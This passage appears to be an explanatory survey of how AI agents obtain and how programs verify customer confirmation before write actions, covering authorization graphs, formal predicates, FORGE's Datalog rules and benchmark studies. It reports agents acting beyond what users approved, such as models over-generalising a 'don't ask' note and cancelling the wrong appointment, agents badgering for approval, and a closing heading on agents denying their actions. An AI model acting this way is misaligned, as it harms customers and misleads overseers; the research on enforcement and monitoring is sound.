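A price that is correct when the agent states it can rise before the agent acts. The European Banking Federation asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) about online groceries, whose final price depends on what the shop weighs out, which may happen after the customer has left the website. The EBA answered that if the exact amount is known in advance, the final amount must be the same. If it isn't known, a card payment can go ahead at or below the amount the customer agreed to. If the final amount is higher, the bank must authenticate the customer again or decline the payment.

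The rule for known amounts is stricter than necessary for a conversation about a keyboard, since it would void a yes to $20 if the price fell to $18. A rise to $22 is also small, but the customer agreed to $20, and the agent can't know the highest price they would have accepted.

A change of topic doesn't cancel a yes. If the customer says "yes", asks two questions about the returns policy, and the agent then makes the swap, the swap is still what the customer agreed to. The reader should still check whether anything in between changed the terms or the customer's mind. A yes from five minutes ago is normally fine, but if the customer returns the next day, the agent should ask again because the price or the stock may have changed. CapLease gives each approval a start and an end, while the retail policy sets no time limit.

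A *withdrawal* is a later user message that cancels or changes an earlier acceptance, such as "actually, leave it". Any call after that is unconfirmed. "Wait" or "hold on" should also stop the agent until the user says to continue. It makes sense to require less clarity for a withdrawal than for a yes, because stopping by mistake loses only a few seconds, while the agent may not be able to undo an action it takes by mistake.

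A withdrawal has to reach the agent before the action starts. CapLease puts withdrawals and the start of each execution in one ordered record, so whichever comes first takes effect. A customer who writes "stop" after the swap has gone through is asking for a new action, and reversing the swap, if that is possible, would need its own confirmation. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already given. Chat customers can still type "stop" at any time.

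### The Authorization Closure Graph

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, propose a way to keep track of all this automatically. Their program maintains a graph of what the user has approved and checks it before each write action. The graph has three kinds of node:

- *authority* nodes record what the user has permitted, such as a fare of up to $100;
- *evidence* nodes record facts from a trusted source, such as a current fare of $80;
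- *derived* nodes record values and consequences that the program works out from other nodes, such as a payment of $80.

Each derived node has arrows coming from the nodes it depends on, called its parents. Every node has a version number, and a derived node also stores its parents' version numbers. If the fare rises to $120, the fare node gets a new version number, so the one stored in the payment node no longer matches. The program marks the payment as out of date and recalculates it as $120. The payment is now current, but the user hasn't authorized it because it exceeds the $100 limit. Approvals that don't depend on the fare stay the same.

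Whether a derived node *v* has authority depends on its mode, which the developer sets in advance:

- **Inherit:** auth(v) = avail(v) × ∏ auth(u)
- **Bounded:** auth(v) = avail(v) × b(v) × ∏ auth(u)
- **Confirm:** auth(v) = avail(v) × q(v)

Every term is 0 or 1, so a single 0 removes the authority. Avail(v) is 1 if the value is current, b(v) is 1 if it is within the user's limit, and q(v) is 1 if the user has approved this version of it. The product covers the parents *u* whose permission has to carry over. Inherit therefore suits a value that adds nothing new, Bounded suits a price under a cap, and Confirm is for consequences that need their own yes.

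Suppose a customer pays for a $348 flight with a $500 non-refundable certificate. The unused balance disappears:

$500 − $348 = $152

The customer may have approved the flight and the use of the certificate, which are the arguments of the call. The $152 loss isn't an argument, so a reader who only compared the call with the proposal would find that they match. In the graph, the loss is a derived node in Confirm mode, and q stays at 0 until the customer approves losing $152. If the fare later rose to $360, the loss would shrink to $140, but the program would ask again because the earlier approval was for an older version.

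A user can approve several actions as a group. Wang and colleagues give the example of booking two passengers on the same flight and date, each with their own seat. Changing the date affects both bookings, while changing one passenger's seat affects only that passenger's booking. Approving the group doesn't approve every consequence of the actions in it, so forfeiting a balance would still need a separate yes.

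When the agent proposes a write action, the program checks the relevant part of the graph, then authorizes the call, blocks it if it breaks a business rule that the customer can't waive, or works out what is missing. In the last case, it requests only what it can't derive. If a missing fare determines two other values, it looks up the fare and derives the other two. The customer can raise their own price limit but can't make a non-refundable ticket refundable by saying yes.

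The program shows the user the exact call and its consequences, and treats the action as approved only if the user replies "CONFIRM". It therefore doesn't have to interpret replies like "sure, whatever". Unlike a simulated customer, a real one might be irritated to type "yes, please" and get the same screen back. Each confirmation permits one execution of one unchanged action, and the program checks all the versions again just before it sends the call.

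Wang and colleagues tested the system with three models on τ²-bench's 50 airline and 114 retail tasks. They counted an action as safe if it complied with the policy and had adequate authorization. Two language-model reviewers judged each write action without knowing which system had produced it, and a person settled their disagreements. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result without the graph, then with it.

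| Tasks and model | Safe write actions | Tasks completed with no unsafe write |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.3% → 100% | 60.0% → 80.0% |
| Airline, GPT-5.6-Terra | 49.1% → 87.9% | 50.0% → 64.0% |
| Airline, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 58.4% → 94.7% | 50.0% → 72.0% |
| Retail, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.2% → 99.2% | 86.8% → 85.1% |
| Retail, GPT-5.6-Terra | 90.3% → 99.3% | 59.6% → 69.3% |
| Retail, Gemini-3.6-Flash | 93.4% → 100% | 78.1% → 82.5% |

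The number of conversations with an unsafe write fell from 75 to 8. These figures include writes that break any part of the policy, not only binding. In one airline conversation, the agent without the graph cancelled an ineligible reservation with the customer's approval. A simpler system that also required confirmation of the exact action had 41 unsafe conversations, so the graph seems to add protection beyond a strict confirmation check.

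Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system and reran the airline tasks. The table totals the results for the three models, so each version covers 150 conversations.

| Version | Conversations with an unsafe write |
|---|---|
| No graph or checks | 49 |
| Checks each action, but doesn't repair or remember approvals | 19 |
| Checks and repairs, but forgets approvals between actions | 14 |
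| Discards every approval after a relevant change | 21 |
| Asks for everything missing, even what it could derive | 16 |
| Doesn't ask separately about consequences such as the $152 loss | 18 |
| Keeps separate permissions instead of group ones | 18 |
| Full system | 6 |

Most of the improvement comes from having checks at all. The smaller differences are harder to trust because each version attempted each task only once per model. Discarding approvals also led to more unsafe writes, which is odd because it should only have made the agent ask more often.

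The graph depends on developers listing each tool's consequences in advance. If nobody had listed the forfeited balance, the program would never have prompted the user about it. Other policy enforcement programs, including FORGE from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), also deny calls when consent is missing.

### "Just handle it, don't ask"

Some customers try to give permission for everything at once. Suppose the keyboard customer asks to change their address, the agent asks them to confirm, and they reply, "Just handle it, don't ask." They have plainly approved the address change. They might also mean to approve any later actions in this conversation, or in every future one. As with the early yes in entry 1, they don't yet know the terms of those later actions.

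The retail policy doesn't let customers waive confirmation, so the agent still has to ask before the keyboard swap. An operator could reasonably allow waivers, perhaps up to a set amount, since one could argue that customers should be free to waive a rule that protects them.

The instruction can spread much further when an agent has a memory. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had models do 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old file or revoking an unused token. The first time the model asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask, in one of six phrasings. The 20 chores and six phrasings made 120 sessions per model. The model could save notes for later sessions, and its instructions encouraged it to record things about the user that would help in future.

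In one session, a user asked a model to delete a TODO file and answered its question with "Just handle it, don't ask." The model wrote in its notes, "Prefers decisive action without confirmation prompts — just handle tasks directly." In a later session, a user asked the model to cancel a duplicate appointment. The two appointments were actually for different people, which an optional check would have revealed. Without the note, the model ran the check in all ten attempts and cancelled nothing. With the note, it skipped the check and cancelled the appointment all ten times.

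The main tests used new sessions with 200 simulated high-stakes tasks, half everyday and half coding. In each, the model could discover a reason to consult the user before acting, and its instructions told it to be careful with irreversible actions. A model judge gave the original chores a median stakes rating of 2 out of 10 and the later tasks 9. The table shows how often five of Anthropic's models acted without consulting the user on the everyday tasks.

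| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Model's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 34% | 79% |
| Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Permission that users gave during coding tasks had a similar effect on unrelated parts of their lives. The notes were part of the cause. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the notes stated a standing rule, and judges rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. But more careful note-taking would not be enough to prevent the problem. Transcripts also had an effect, even though they preserved the user's exact words and the context, and notes that judges rated as relatively narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest.

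Because Liang and colleagues scripted the chores and designed the later tasks so that the old permission never applied, these rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The newest models in the table were much less affected. GPT-5.6 wrote standing rules in only 15% of its notes, but they still made it more likely to act unsafely.

In these experiments, a note the agent had written after a different task arrived as a user message at the start of the new session. Someone reading the log could easily take "does not want to be asked" as something the user had just said.

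### Narrow and broad binding

Under *narrow binding*, a yes covers one execution of the action exactly as the agent proposed it. Under *broad binding*, it covers whatever the agent reasonably needs to do to give the customer what they wanted. Both give the same result in many cases.

| Case | Narrow binding | Broad binding |
|---|---|---|
| The agent charges the gift card instead of the card it proposed | Not confirmed | Confirmed, because the customer wanted the swap |
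| The price rises from $20 to $22 | Not confirmed | Probably confirmed |
| The agent replaces one of three approved actions with a similar one | The replacement needs a new yes | Confirmed if it serves the same purpose |
| The customer said "don't ask" about an earlier task | Not confirmed | Perhaps confirmed |
| The agent repeats a call that had no effect | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| A timed-out transfer goes through twice | Only one is confirmed | Only one is confirmed |
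| The topic changes, but the terms stay the same | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| The customer withdraws before the call | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The two approaches give different results in the first four cases, where the agent has to guess what else the customer would have accepted. Broad binding works well when the guess is right. A customer who wanted a quiet keyboard may be glad that the agent didn't interrupt them over $2. But broad binding treats the customer as having made a decision they never made, and the agent has an incentive to assume the customer would agree because that lets it finish the task.

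Binding each yes narrowly makes the agent ask more often, and people who see the same question repeatedly may stop reading it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* found that commercial agents tend to either ask constantly or have an AI system that users can't always control approve actions automatically. A third option is to let users write their own rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), user-written rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model.

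Wang and colleagues measured both problems in a second test, ClosureBench. They built 936 cases around 13 tool calls from recorded conversations. In most cases, the facts or the user's permissions changed before the call. A system that relied on old approvals acted unsafely in 702 cases. One that discarded all old approvals and started again never acted unsafely, but it reached the right outcome in 25% of cases when it could get answers to four requests. With the same limit on requests, the graph reached the right outcome in 91.7% of cases, also without an unsafe action. Wang and colleagues designed the changes themselves, so these numbers measure how each approach handles changes, not how often changes happen.

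Narrow binding fits the retail policy better, because there would be little point in listing an action's details if the agent could then change them. The agent needn't ask for confirmation very repeatedly, because it can get broader permission in the customer's own words by asking for one yes to a list or for a maximum price.

Even when each call matches a yes, the calls together can add up to something the user had ruled out. Suppose a customer says at the start that they don't want to spend more than $50 in total, then approves three separate $20 charges. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses cases like this by showing the user the combined consequence before the next action. Here, the agent would have to mention the $60 total when it asked about the third charge.

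## Writing confirmation as a test that can be run on a log

Definitions of disclosure, acceptance, binding and withdrawal can be combined into a *confirmation predicate*, a true-or-false condition that a program computes from the log for each write action. It is true if the agent proposed the action and disclosed the required details, the customer accepted that proposal, nothing afterwards cancelled or changed the acceptance, and the arguments of the call match what the customer accepted.

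### The predicate in logical notation

Confirmed(w) ⇔ ∃p ∃r [ p < r < w ∧ Discloses(p, w) ∧ Accepts(r, p) ∧ Matches(w, p, r) ∧ ¬∃x ( r < x < w ∧ Ends(x, r) ) ]

Here w is the write action, p is a proposal by the agent, r is a reply by the customer, and x is any other event in the log. The symbol ⇔ means "exactly when", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The sign < means "comes earlier in the log than". The formula relies on four smaller conditions:

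- Discloses(p, w) is true if the proposal correctly states every detail that the policy requires for this action.
- Accepts(r, p) is true if the reply agrees to that proposal in words.
- Matches(w, p, r) is true if every argument of the call has the value in the proposal, or the value the customer put in its place in the reply.
- Ends(x, r) is true if x is a withdrawal, a change in the terms, or a successful call that has already used up the yes.

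Matches doesn't check the $20 in the keyboard log because it isn't an argument of the shop's modification tool. Discloses has to check it by comparing the agent's figure with the prices the lookup returned. If the price changes after the customer's reply, Ends becomes true.

Three of the conditions use p, so the same proposal has to satisfy all three. If the formula allowed one proposal to disclose the details and the customer to accept a different one, a yes to an address change could count as confirmation of a keyboard swap that the customer was still considering.

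The policy decides which actions need the test, so the complete rule is

Covered(w) → Confirmed(w)

where → means "if … then". For the telecom agent's payment requests, which need no prior yes, Covered is false.

The formula doesn't define what counts as acceptance, so a strict grader and a lenient one may disagree about "Sure, whatever." They can still use the same formula with different definitions of Accepts, and they will know which condition they disagree about. A program should report which condition failed along with its verdict, because an agent that never asked needs a different fix from one that charged the wrong card.

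### The same rule written with "since"

*Past-time temporal logic* is a notation for conditions about what has happened so far. Its operator S stands for "since". The expression φ S ψ is true at a given event if ψ was true at that event or an earlier one, and φ has been true at every event after that. With this operator, the rule becomes

□ ( write(a) → ● ( ¬end(a) S yes(a) ) )

yes(a) = accept ∧ ● ( ¬other(a) S ask(a) )

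The symbol □ means "at every event in the log", and ● means "at the event just before". The letter a stands for one action with particular arguments, so a swap charged to a credit card and the same swap charged to a gift card are different values of a. The formula must hold for every a that the policy covers.

When the agent proposes action a with the required details, ask(a) is true. If it then asks about something else, other(a) is true. If the customer replies by agreeing to whatever the agent last proposed, accept is true. So yes(a) is true only if the customer accepts while a is still the latest proposal. The condition end(a) covers the same events as Ends. In words, whenever the agent takes a write action, the customer must have said yes to exactly that action, and nothing has ended the permission since.

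This version is slightly stricter than the first. If the customer replies "yes, but use my gift card", the agent has to propose the swap again with the gift card before the customer can say yes to it.

The advantage of "since" is that a program can update the answer one event at a time:

permitted(a, i) = yes(a, i) ∨ ( permitted(a, i − 1) ∧ ¬end(a, i) )

Here i is the number of the log entry and ∨ means "or". No action is permitted at the start. The program stores only the latest proposal and one true-or-false value for each action, so it can run during the conversation and block a call, or afterwards on the log. The table shows its results for the keyboard log, assuming that "your card" means the customer's credit card and that "Sure, whatever" counts as acceptance.

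| Entry | Event | Credit card permitted? | Gift card permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer requests the swap and adds "Yes, go ahead" | No | No |
| 2 | The agent looks up the order | No | No |
| 3 | The agent proposes a charge to "your card" | No | No |
| 4 | The customer replies "Sure, whatever" | Yes | No |
| 5 | The agent charges the gift card | Yes | No, so the call breaks the rule |

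The "yes" in entry 1 has no effect because the agent hadn't proposed anything yet.

### How programs obtain the facts

Neither formula interprets language. Something else has to establish that a message proposes an action or accepts one, and most mistakes happen there.

Before testing a log for confirmation, it helps to decide which parts of the log can establish each condition. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system that turns a policy into a graph of required steps. A language model called the verifier tracks the conversation through the graph and alerts the agent to the missing step. It accepts facts and eligibility only when tool results confirm them, but it accepts the user's messages as evidence of their choices and consent.

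| What the grader needs to know | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Whether the customer was told the details | The agent's messages |
| Whether those details were correct | Tool results |
| Whether the customer accepted or withdrew | The customer's messages |
| What the agent actually did | The tool call and its result |

An agent's statement that "you confirmed this earlier" therefore doesn't prove that the customer consented, just as a customer's statement that an order is still pending doesn't prove that it is. The telecom payment request is an exception, because the customer accepts it by using their own tool.

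The simplest method is a word search, but it can match a word used in a different sense. An earlier version of FORGE, a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, used word searches to determine why a customer wanted to cancel a flight. That version, printed in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* under the name PCAS, treated the letters "accident" as a sign that the customer had booked by mistake, and blocked the cancellation. It would also have blocked a customer who gave a car accident as the reason. It treated "sick" as a sign of a valid medical reason, so it would have accepted "I'm sick of these delays" as one.

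An LLM judge, a language model that receives the log and a criterion and returns a verdict, can avoid those mistakes, but it can also lose track of which record a fact belongs to. The *Tau2 Airline Benchmark* from SASY, the toolkit that distributes FORGE, includes a customer who wants to cancel a basic-economy reservation that doesn't qualify. The agent has also seen the same customer's business-class reservation, which does. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.5 handled all five attempts correctly when it read an ordinary transcript, but only three of five when it received the events as a graph. A much weaker model handled two correctly with the transcript and one with the graph. Five attempts are very few, and the test concerned eligibility rather than consent. Still, a judge could attach a yes to the wrong reservation in the same way.

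Another method is to turn what people say into structured records, as MENTOR does with its pseudo tool calls. After "Sure, whatever", for example, a program could add a log entry with the kind of reply, the order number and the proposal the customer was answering. A rule that handles only tool calls can then use the entry. The typical error is leaving out something that mattered. If "yes, if it's free" becomes "confirmed: true", later steps will treat it as an unconditional yes, and nobody will notice without rereading the message. A record should therefore keep the customer's exact words, or at least a link to them.

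Agent-C shows why someone might want to record confirmations as tool events. Its specifications describe traces of tool calls. They can require an agent to look up an order before modifying it, or require two calls to use the same order number. They cannot refer directly to a customer typing "yes", because that is not a tool call, but they could refer to it indirectly if a reliable program had first recorded it as a tool event.

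The agent can also request permission through a tool, as in the design called Verifiable Agent Insurance. The request and the answer then appear in the log as a tool call and a result, with the action's arguments in separate fields, so nobody has to interpret a chat message to find them. This works only if the answer comes from the customer. If the agent fills in a "confirmed" field itself, the log records only the agent's opinion. The agent may also skip the tool, describe the action misleadingly in the request, or keep asking until the customer agrees.

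An experiment in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* shows both the strength and the last of these weaknesses. It used MALADE, a group of cooperating agents that answers questions about drug effects. One agent had to obtain a supervisor's approval through a tool before it queried a US Food and Drug Administration database. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With enforcement, FORGE blocked every unapproved query, and the agents then obtained approval and finished the task. Because the approval was a tool result, FORGE could check that it belonged to the current session. But FORGE's error message also included an instruction to repeat the request until the supervisor approved. This was done deliberately to test persistence, and the supervisor was simulated. If an agent kept asking a real customer until they gave in, the log would end with an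 approval that looked valid.

No single method has to supply every fact. Suppose a program judges each of the predicate's four smaller conditions correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It will find all four in order for only

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

of the actions that customers properly confirmed, and will wrongly accuse the agent in the other 19%. If ordinary software compares the arguments and never gets them wrong, three uncertain conditions remain and the figure rises to 0.95³ ≈ 86%. The 95% is invented, but it is a good reason to leave order, arguments and prices to software and give a judge only the questions that require reading.

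### When a program should check

A program could check after every message or only when the agent attempts a write action. Kang and colleagues prove that an ideal checker that can block actions prevents every procedural violation if and only if it examines every action that could be the first to break the procedure. Checking only write actions is too late for some telecom procedures, in which the agent must diagnose a fault, give instructions and verify the result in that order, sometimes without performing a write action itself.

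Checking at the call is early enough for the confirmation rule, because an agent that has forgotten to mention the price or ask the question can still do both until it makes the call. Kang and colleagues' count of policy requirements supports this. Nearly all the requirements in the retail policy concern procedure, but only 3.6% depend on an ordered series of steps, compared with 54% in telecom.

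Their results fit this too. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 19% to 61% in telecom, but only from 60% to 61% in retail. These figures don't show how often the verifier was right about consent. After each user message, the system intercepted only the first write action that the workflow didn't allow, so an agent that ignored the warning and immediately repeated the call could get it through. A reader of such a log would still need to test the write actions that went ahead.

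### FORGE's two confirmation rules

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a logical language that researchers originally developed for querying databases. The rule that requires confirmation for airline bookings is

Deny(a) :- Actions(a), is_tool(a, "book_reservation"), not UserConfirmed().

The sign ":-" means "if" and each comma means "and". FORGE denies action a if a is a call to the booking tool and FORGE can't establish that the user has confirmed. The written airline policy leaves cancellations out of its list of actions, so anyone who turns it into a program has to decide whether they need confirmation. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* requires confirmation for every tool that changes a reservation, including cancellations.

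The brackets after UserConfirmed are empty, so the condition doesn't refer to any action. The paper states that the confirmation can come from any user message that led to the call, and that FORGE doesn't tie it to the latest turn or to a particular reservation. Suppose a customer agrees to add a bag to one reservation, then asks what it would cost to change the flights on another. If the agent changes those flights without asking, the earlier yes still satisfies the airline confirmation rule.

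The retail rule is stricter:

Deny(a) :- Actions(a), IsWriteTool(a), not UserConfirmed(), not PreservedConfirmation(a).

PreservedConfirmation refers to the action. An earlier yes can carry over after a change of topic, but only if the agent's proposal matched the call's arguments and the user said yes to that specific order.

The paper prints both rules but doesn't define UserConfirmed. It may be a word search, like those in the earlier version, which Kang and colleagues describe as reducing dialogue to predicates or keyword matching. But it could also be something else, since FORGE can call outside functions, including classifiers. SASY's *Translate a Policy* describes a service that converts written policies into Datalog and puts any functions they need for text matching or date arithmetic in a separate file. Someone who reviewed only the rules could therefore approve a policy without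 seeing how it recognises the user's confirmation.

FORGE's guarantee depends on these definitions. FORGE blocks every action its policy forbids, provided that every relevant action passes through it and the facts it receives are accurate. But if the policy counts a yes to the wrong reservation as confirmation, FORGE will let the action through.

Datalog treats any fact it can't establish as false. This is cautious for acceptances, because if the program misses a yes, the agent asks again. But if the program misses a withdrawal such as "actually, leave it", it will treat the earlier yes as still valid. A program should therefore require clearer evidence of an acceptance than of a withdrawal. Neither of the printed confirmation rules has a separate condition for withdrawals, and it is unclear whether UserConfirmed covers them.

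An unbound condition can fail badly. In SASY's test, a language model translated an airline cancellation policy into Datalog ten times, five from the original text and five from paraphrases. Nine of the translations used a condition that any reservation in the agent's history could satisfy, so the customer's business-class reservation made the basic-economy one look eligible. A hand-written policy that tied the condition to the reservation succeeded in all five attempts. FORGE's language can therefore express the link, but policy writers have to remember to include it. In another experiment, the FORGE researchers enforced a similar link by letting a coding agent publish its edits only if a passing security scan followed every edit. A scan from before the edit didn't count, much as a yes from before the proposal shouldn't.

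### What FORGE blocked

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tested FORGE on all 114 retail tasks in τ²-bench, using Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Each model attempted each task four times, for a total of 1,368 monitored trials. FORGE denied 153 calls, 27 of them for missing confirmation. That is about one such denial for every 50 conversations, even though the agents had the written policy in their instructions.

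Some of the 27 may not be mistakes by the agents, because customers may have agreed in words that UserConfirmed didn't recognise. FORGE may also have let through some calls that nobody had properly confirmed. The paper doesn't report how many denials a person reading the logs would have agreed with. A denial usually didn't make the conversation fail, since FORGE reports what was missing and the agent can then ask for it. Of the 131 retail trials with a denial of any kind, 108 still succeeded.

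In 600 monitored airline trials, FORGE denied 93 calls, but the paper's breakdown lists none for missing confirmation. The agents may have asked for confirmation every time. But the airline rule can hardly ever deny a call once the customer has confirmed anything, so the lack of these denials is weak evidence that customers confirmed each reservation change separately.

### Why a score based on the final state misses violations

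In the matching retail trials without FORGE, the researchers found two in which the agent changed a customer's address without first getting confirmation, and both trials received full marks.

τ²-bench compares final databases and, for some retail tasks, also checks statements about the conversation, but none of those statements concerns whether a confirmation was valid. After an address change, the database contains the same new address whether or not the agent asked first. The two cases differ only in the order of events, which the database doesn't preserve.

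Such a score does catch an unconfirmed action that the customer didn't want, because the action leaves the database in the wrong state. It therefore tests whether the agent correctly guessed what the customer wanted. Guessing is easy with simulated customers, who have a fixed goal and often state it in their first message. An agent that never asked for confirmation could score well with them and still charge real customers for things they would have declined if told the price.

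The same researchers searched all 1,368 unmonitored retail trials for violations of two other rules about the sequence of actions. In 17 trials, the agent looked at product information before verifying the customer's identity, and 13 of those trials received full marks. In three others, the agent modified an order's items and then changed an address in a later turn, when the policy no longer allowed it. All three received full marks because the same changes in the permitted sequence would have produced the same database. The researchers didn't report a similar search for missing confirmations, so the two address changes are a minimum count of missing confirmations and can't be turned into a rate.

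A benchmark could fix this by requiring both the right final state and a true confirmation predicate for every write action the policy covers. It would also have to stop simulated customers from leaving too soon, because otherwise a log can contain a valid yes but no write action to test. FORGE changed the simulator's instructions so that a customer wouldn't end the conversation in the message that gave consent.

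Confirmation is also harder to check when an agent makes several calls at once. In the unmonitored retail trials, 20.6% of the turns with tool calls contained more than one, although the policy forbids this. If a turn contains two write actions, the customer cannot reply between them, so the grader has to find an earlier acceptance for each.

### Three rules applied to the keyboard log

A *keyword rule* treats a write action as confirmed if any earlier customer message contains the word "yes". An *unbound rule* requires the customer to have accepted some proposal earlier in the conversation, but doesn't check which one. The table compares both with the full predicate, on the keyboard log and six variations of it. In every log except the original, the agent charges the credit card, and "your card" clearly means that card.

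| What happens | Keyword rule | Unbound rule | Full predicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original log, in which the agent charges the gift card | Confirmed | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| The agent charges the credit card it proposed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| The same, but entry 1 lacks "Yes, go ahead" | Not confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| The agent makes the swap straight after the lookup | Confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
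| The customer confirms an address change, then the agent makes the swap without asking | Confirmed | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| The customer adds "actually, leave it" after entry 4 | Confirmed | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| A new lookup after entry 4 shows a difference of $22 | Confirmed | Confirmed | Not confirmed |

The keyword rule always matches the "Yes" in entry 1, which the customer wrote before hearing the price. When the agent charges the right card, the rule gives the correct result, but only because of that message. Without that "Yes", the rule would flag an agent that did nothing wrong, because "Sure, whatever" doesn't contain "yes".

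The full predicate is true only when the customer has accepted a proposal, which is enough to satisfy the unbound rule. So if both use the same definition of acceptance, the unbound rule can miss violations but won't flag an action that satisfies the full predicate. This makes it a useful first filter for a large collection of logs. Any covered action that fails the unbound rule is a violation, and only the rest need the slower comparison of proposals and arguments.

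The full predicate's results also depend on how the grader defines disclosure. A grader who thinks entry 3 should also have ruled out cancellation would mark every row as not confirmed, including the two that now pass.

FORGE's retail rules might allow the call in the original log. "Sure, whatever" comes immediately before the call, so if UserConfirmed counts it as a yes, the call satisfies the confirmation rule even though nothing compares it with the proposal. A separate rule denies any modification that doesn't use the order's original payment method, unless the customer has chosen another. That rule would block the charge to the gift card if the customer had originally paid by credit card. If they had paid with the gift card, FORGE would allow the charge, even if the customer took "your card" to mean a credit card.

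## How accurately people and language models apply the test

Two readers who apply the same confirmation test to the same log may disagree about what the messages mean. Studies of this disagreement compare readers with each other or with a program.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which two readers choose the same label, but this share can be high by luck. Suppose two people each label 100 replies and each call 80 of them acceptances and 20 acknowledgements. Even if they had labelled at random, they would agree on about 68, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

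κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two people agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agree on 90 replies, κ = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, had two LLM judges read simulated bank conversations alongside the agent's actions and label any message that misdescribed what the agent had done. The judges agreed on 98.4% of the conversations. But most conversations contained nothing to report, so kappa was lower, at 0.84. (These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement.)

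Huyut also labelled 100 conversations without seeing the judges' labels. Huyut's kappa with the two judges was 0.81 and 0.92 on whether a message denied an action the agent had taken, but at most 0.09 on whether a message was misleading about the request's status in some other way. The second question is much vaguer, which probably explains most of the difference. Labellers should likewise agree more on "Did the customer agree to pay $20 for the swap?" than on "Was the customer's consent good enough?"

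Huyut had to correct nine labels because the coding sheet left out an identity check that the bank's software had already run, so people need the whole log too. The study had only one human coder, so it can't measure how often two people would agree.

### A judge and a program on the same confirmations

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, came closer to testing an LLM judge on confirmation itself. To measure how often agents broke the airline and retail policies in τ²-bench, they wrote a checker, a program that replays logs against hand-written rules. To audit the checker, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the conversations leading up to 160 write actions, 60 of which the checker had marked as violations, and asked for a second opinion.

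When both applied the same clauses of the policy, they agreed on 51.6% of the actions, with a kappa of 0.02. Yu and colleagues then looked for the cause of each of the 77 disagreements.

| Cause | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| The judge got a fact wrong that the log settles | 30 |
| The judge let one yes cover several announced actions, and the checker didn't | 24 |
| The judge considered whether the agent had listed the details first, and the checker didn't | 19 |
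| The checker missed a violation | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

Some of the judge's factual mistakes were basic. In four cases, it treated a booking made 23 hours earlier as too old for a 24-hour cancellation window.

The 43 disagreements about confirmation are harder to score because nobody established the right answer for each one. One yes to a full list of actions satisfies the policy as written, so the judge's reading seems at least as good as that of Yu and colleagues, who think the wording supports one yes per action. The judge also reasonably considered whether the agent had listed the details, which the checker ignored only because a program can't easily test for it.

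These disagreements were all about binding and disclosure, not about whether the customer's words accepted anything, so the low kappa is poor evidence that the judge can't recognise acceptance.

The measured violation rate depended heavily on how the confirmation requirement was read. The agent was a fairly small model, Gemma 4 26B, with no program to block its calls. If each action needed its own yes, 66.3% of its airline write actions and 30.8% of its retail ones broke the encoded rules. These rates fell to 36.8% and 13.6% if one yes could cover an announced batch. Anyone who publishes a violation rate should therefore say which reading they used.

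### Narrow checks on voice calls

Agreement can be far higher when each question is narrow. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents that handled calls about electricity bills. It assessed each call with separate checks that specify the value to look for, how far the spoken figure may differ from it, the topic it must concern, and the part of the conversation where it must appear. A check has to accept both "sixty-five fifty-two" and "sixty-five dollars and fifty-two cents" as the same payment.

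Meyer and colleagues ran 744 checks on 97 calls, once with ordinary code and once with each of two language models. The models agreed with the code on 99.1% and 98.9% of the checks. In the 15 disagreements, the language model was right seven times and the code eight times.

All the code's errors came from misreading speech. For example, it mistook a postal code for a quantity and confused the number of payments with the number of months. The language models overlooked evidence and sometimes gave verdicts that contradicted the quotes they used as support. The two methods agreed 99% of the time, but their accuracy may be lower because both could have made the same mistake.

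In an earlier comparison, a language model that judged calls against prose descriptions agreed with the code on 76 of 88 calls. Agreement rose to 85 calls with explicit checks. Meyer and colleagues also changed the evidence the model received, so the wording may not explain all of the improvement.

Only one kind of check in the comparison concerns the timing of consent. It requires the agent to quote a payment arrangement, let the caller speak, and only then create the arrangement. The language models agreed with the code on 32 and 33 of the 34 checks of this kind. The check uses the tool calls and the order of turns, but apparently not what the caller said. If so, it would pass even if the caller answered "let me think about it". The high agreement therefore supports using software and language models to check figures and order, but provides little evidence of how well either recognises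 acceptance.

### Agents that deny what they did

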